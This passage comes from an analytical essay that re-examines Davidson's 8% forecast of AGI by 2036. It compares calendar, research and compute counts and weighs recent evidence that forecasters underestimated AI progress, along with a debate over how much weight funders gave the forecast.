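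Faster progress alone could not close this gap. If progress over the next ten years ran at 1.7 times the ordinary pace, the calendar count would give 17/(299 + 70 + 17), or 4.4%, for AGI by 2036. At ten times the ordinary pace it would give 21%, and reaching 50% would require about 37 times. The AI Futures Project's forecast is much higher mainly because its members think AGI requires little further progress. Davidson's isolated forecaster has no information about how much is required.

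There are reasons to be cautious about the November forecast. Under the group's most aggressive model, so large a speed-up by that date had less than a 4% chance, so the estimate showed that the model was wrong, and the group could not say with confidence why. The estimate also covers one company and has a wide range. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

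Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

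The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and in November Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The surveyed researchers knew far more about AI than Davidson's isolated forecaster did, so access to evidence about capabilities did not guarantee a good forecast. Todd traced some of his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of his predictions fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one.

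Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. This fits the slower view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than progress in its capabilities does. Their view can be compatible with an early date for AGI, because Davidson dates AGI from when the software first exists, however long employers take to use it. The time that past technologies such as electrification took to spread may therefore be a better guide to the timing of AI's effects than to the timing of its invention.

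### Whether the 8% was wrong

AI systems that fall short of AGI cannot refute Davidson's forecast of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Even the arrival of AGI before then would not refute it, since events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. But AGI's arrival would count against his forecast relative to higher ones, because someone who had said 50% would have given it about six times the probability.

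Davidson also deliberately left out what AI systems could do, and he listed evidence that should change his result. He thought the gap between AI and human abilities in 2021 made AGI less likely in the next few years, while surveys of AI researchers made it more likely in the coming decades. He added that a forecast like his can be valid but useless if the evidence it excludes is good enough. For example, a rule of succession isn't needed to predict when the next iPhone will go on sale once Apple has announced the date. Evidence about AGI in 2026 is much less conclusive than an announced release date, but there is far more of it than in 2021, so the 8% should have less influence now, even if it was reasonable then.

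### The dispute over its influence

Some people think the forecast had too much influence from the start. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers and forecasters, one critic had the impression that Open Philanthropy and other funders expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did. The critic suspected that funders dismissed this difference as bias among the researchers while giving Davidson's priors far too much weight. The critic also argued that the method should apply to passing the Turing test, a much older goal of AI research, but had failed to predict AI's progress towards that goal.

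The arithmetic supports part of this, if AI did pass the Turing test between 2021 and 2025. The calendar count with Davidson's central inputs gave that a chance of 5/368, or 1.4%. With one virtual success and a count starting in 1956, a more optimistic first-trial probability could have raised the forecast to at most 5/69, or about 7%. But Davidson chose his inputs for AGI, and he held that other milestones need different ones. Picking a single goal after seeing the progress is also a weak test, because it leaves out the ambitious goals that nobody reached in those years.

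Others in the discussion defended a later forecast than the typical safety researcher's, arguing that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, so the field's median forecast may be too early. The critic replied that funders are also a selected group, chosen as generalists and inclined towards economic arguments. Kokotajlo agreed that biases run in both directions, but preferred to debate how much computing power AGI would need rather than guess whose bias was larger.

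There is little public evidence that Open Philanthropy adopted the 8%. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, wrote in 2016 that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with this estimate, and his 8% was slightly below what Karnofsky had published five years earlier. The comparison doesn't show how much weight the organisation's other staff gave the 8% when they made grants.

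Davidson soon turned to a different kind of model, which he published for Open Philanthropy in 2023. It uses neither trials nor the rule of succession. It starts from an estimate of the computing needed to train AGI and simulates how spending grows and chips and algorithms improve as AI takes over more of the work. The critic objected to this model too, because its default estimate of the computing required was far above what most safety researchers believed. The disagreement had moved from how to count failures to how much computing AGI needs, which people can debate using evidence from existing systems.

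### What could separate the counts

More years without AGI will provide little evidence about which count is best. In Davidson's central mixture, the absence of AGI from 2021 to 2026 lowers the combined weight on the compute counts only from 29% to 27%. Ten more years without AGI, with spending on the largest training run reaching $100 billion, would lower it to 26%. Every count in the mixture gives AGI a low chance over these periods, so none loses much weight when AGI doesn't arrive.

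The arrival of AGI would be far more informative, though too late to help forecast it. If it came in 2027 and computing had kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the weight on the compute counts would rise from 27% to 69%. Together, the compute counts imply a chance of about 1.8% that AGI arrives that year, compared with 0.5% for the research count and 0.3% for the calendar count.

Before AGI arrives, progress on tests such as FrontierMath cannot directly show which count is best, because none of them predicts a test score. Such progress could still provide indirect evidence if research and computing grew at very different rates. Suppose a chip shortage stopped the largest training runs from growing while the number of researchers kept rising. If AI then improved as quickly as before, the compute count would lose support, and if progress stalled, the research count would. A steady pace would still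 not distinguish the research count from the calendar count unless research also sped up or slowed down sharply.

The speed-up that METR estimated is evidence against counting every year equally, because a calendar year at Anthropic now appears to contain more progress than it used to. But it doesn't show whether it is better to count research or computing instead, because the extra research comes from AI systems that run on the company's computers.
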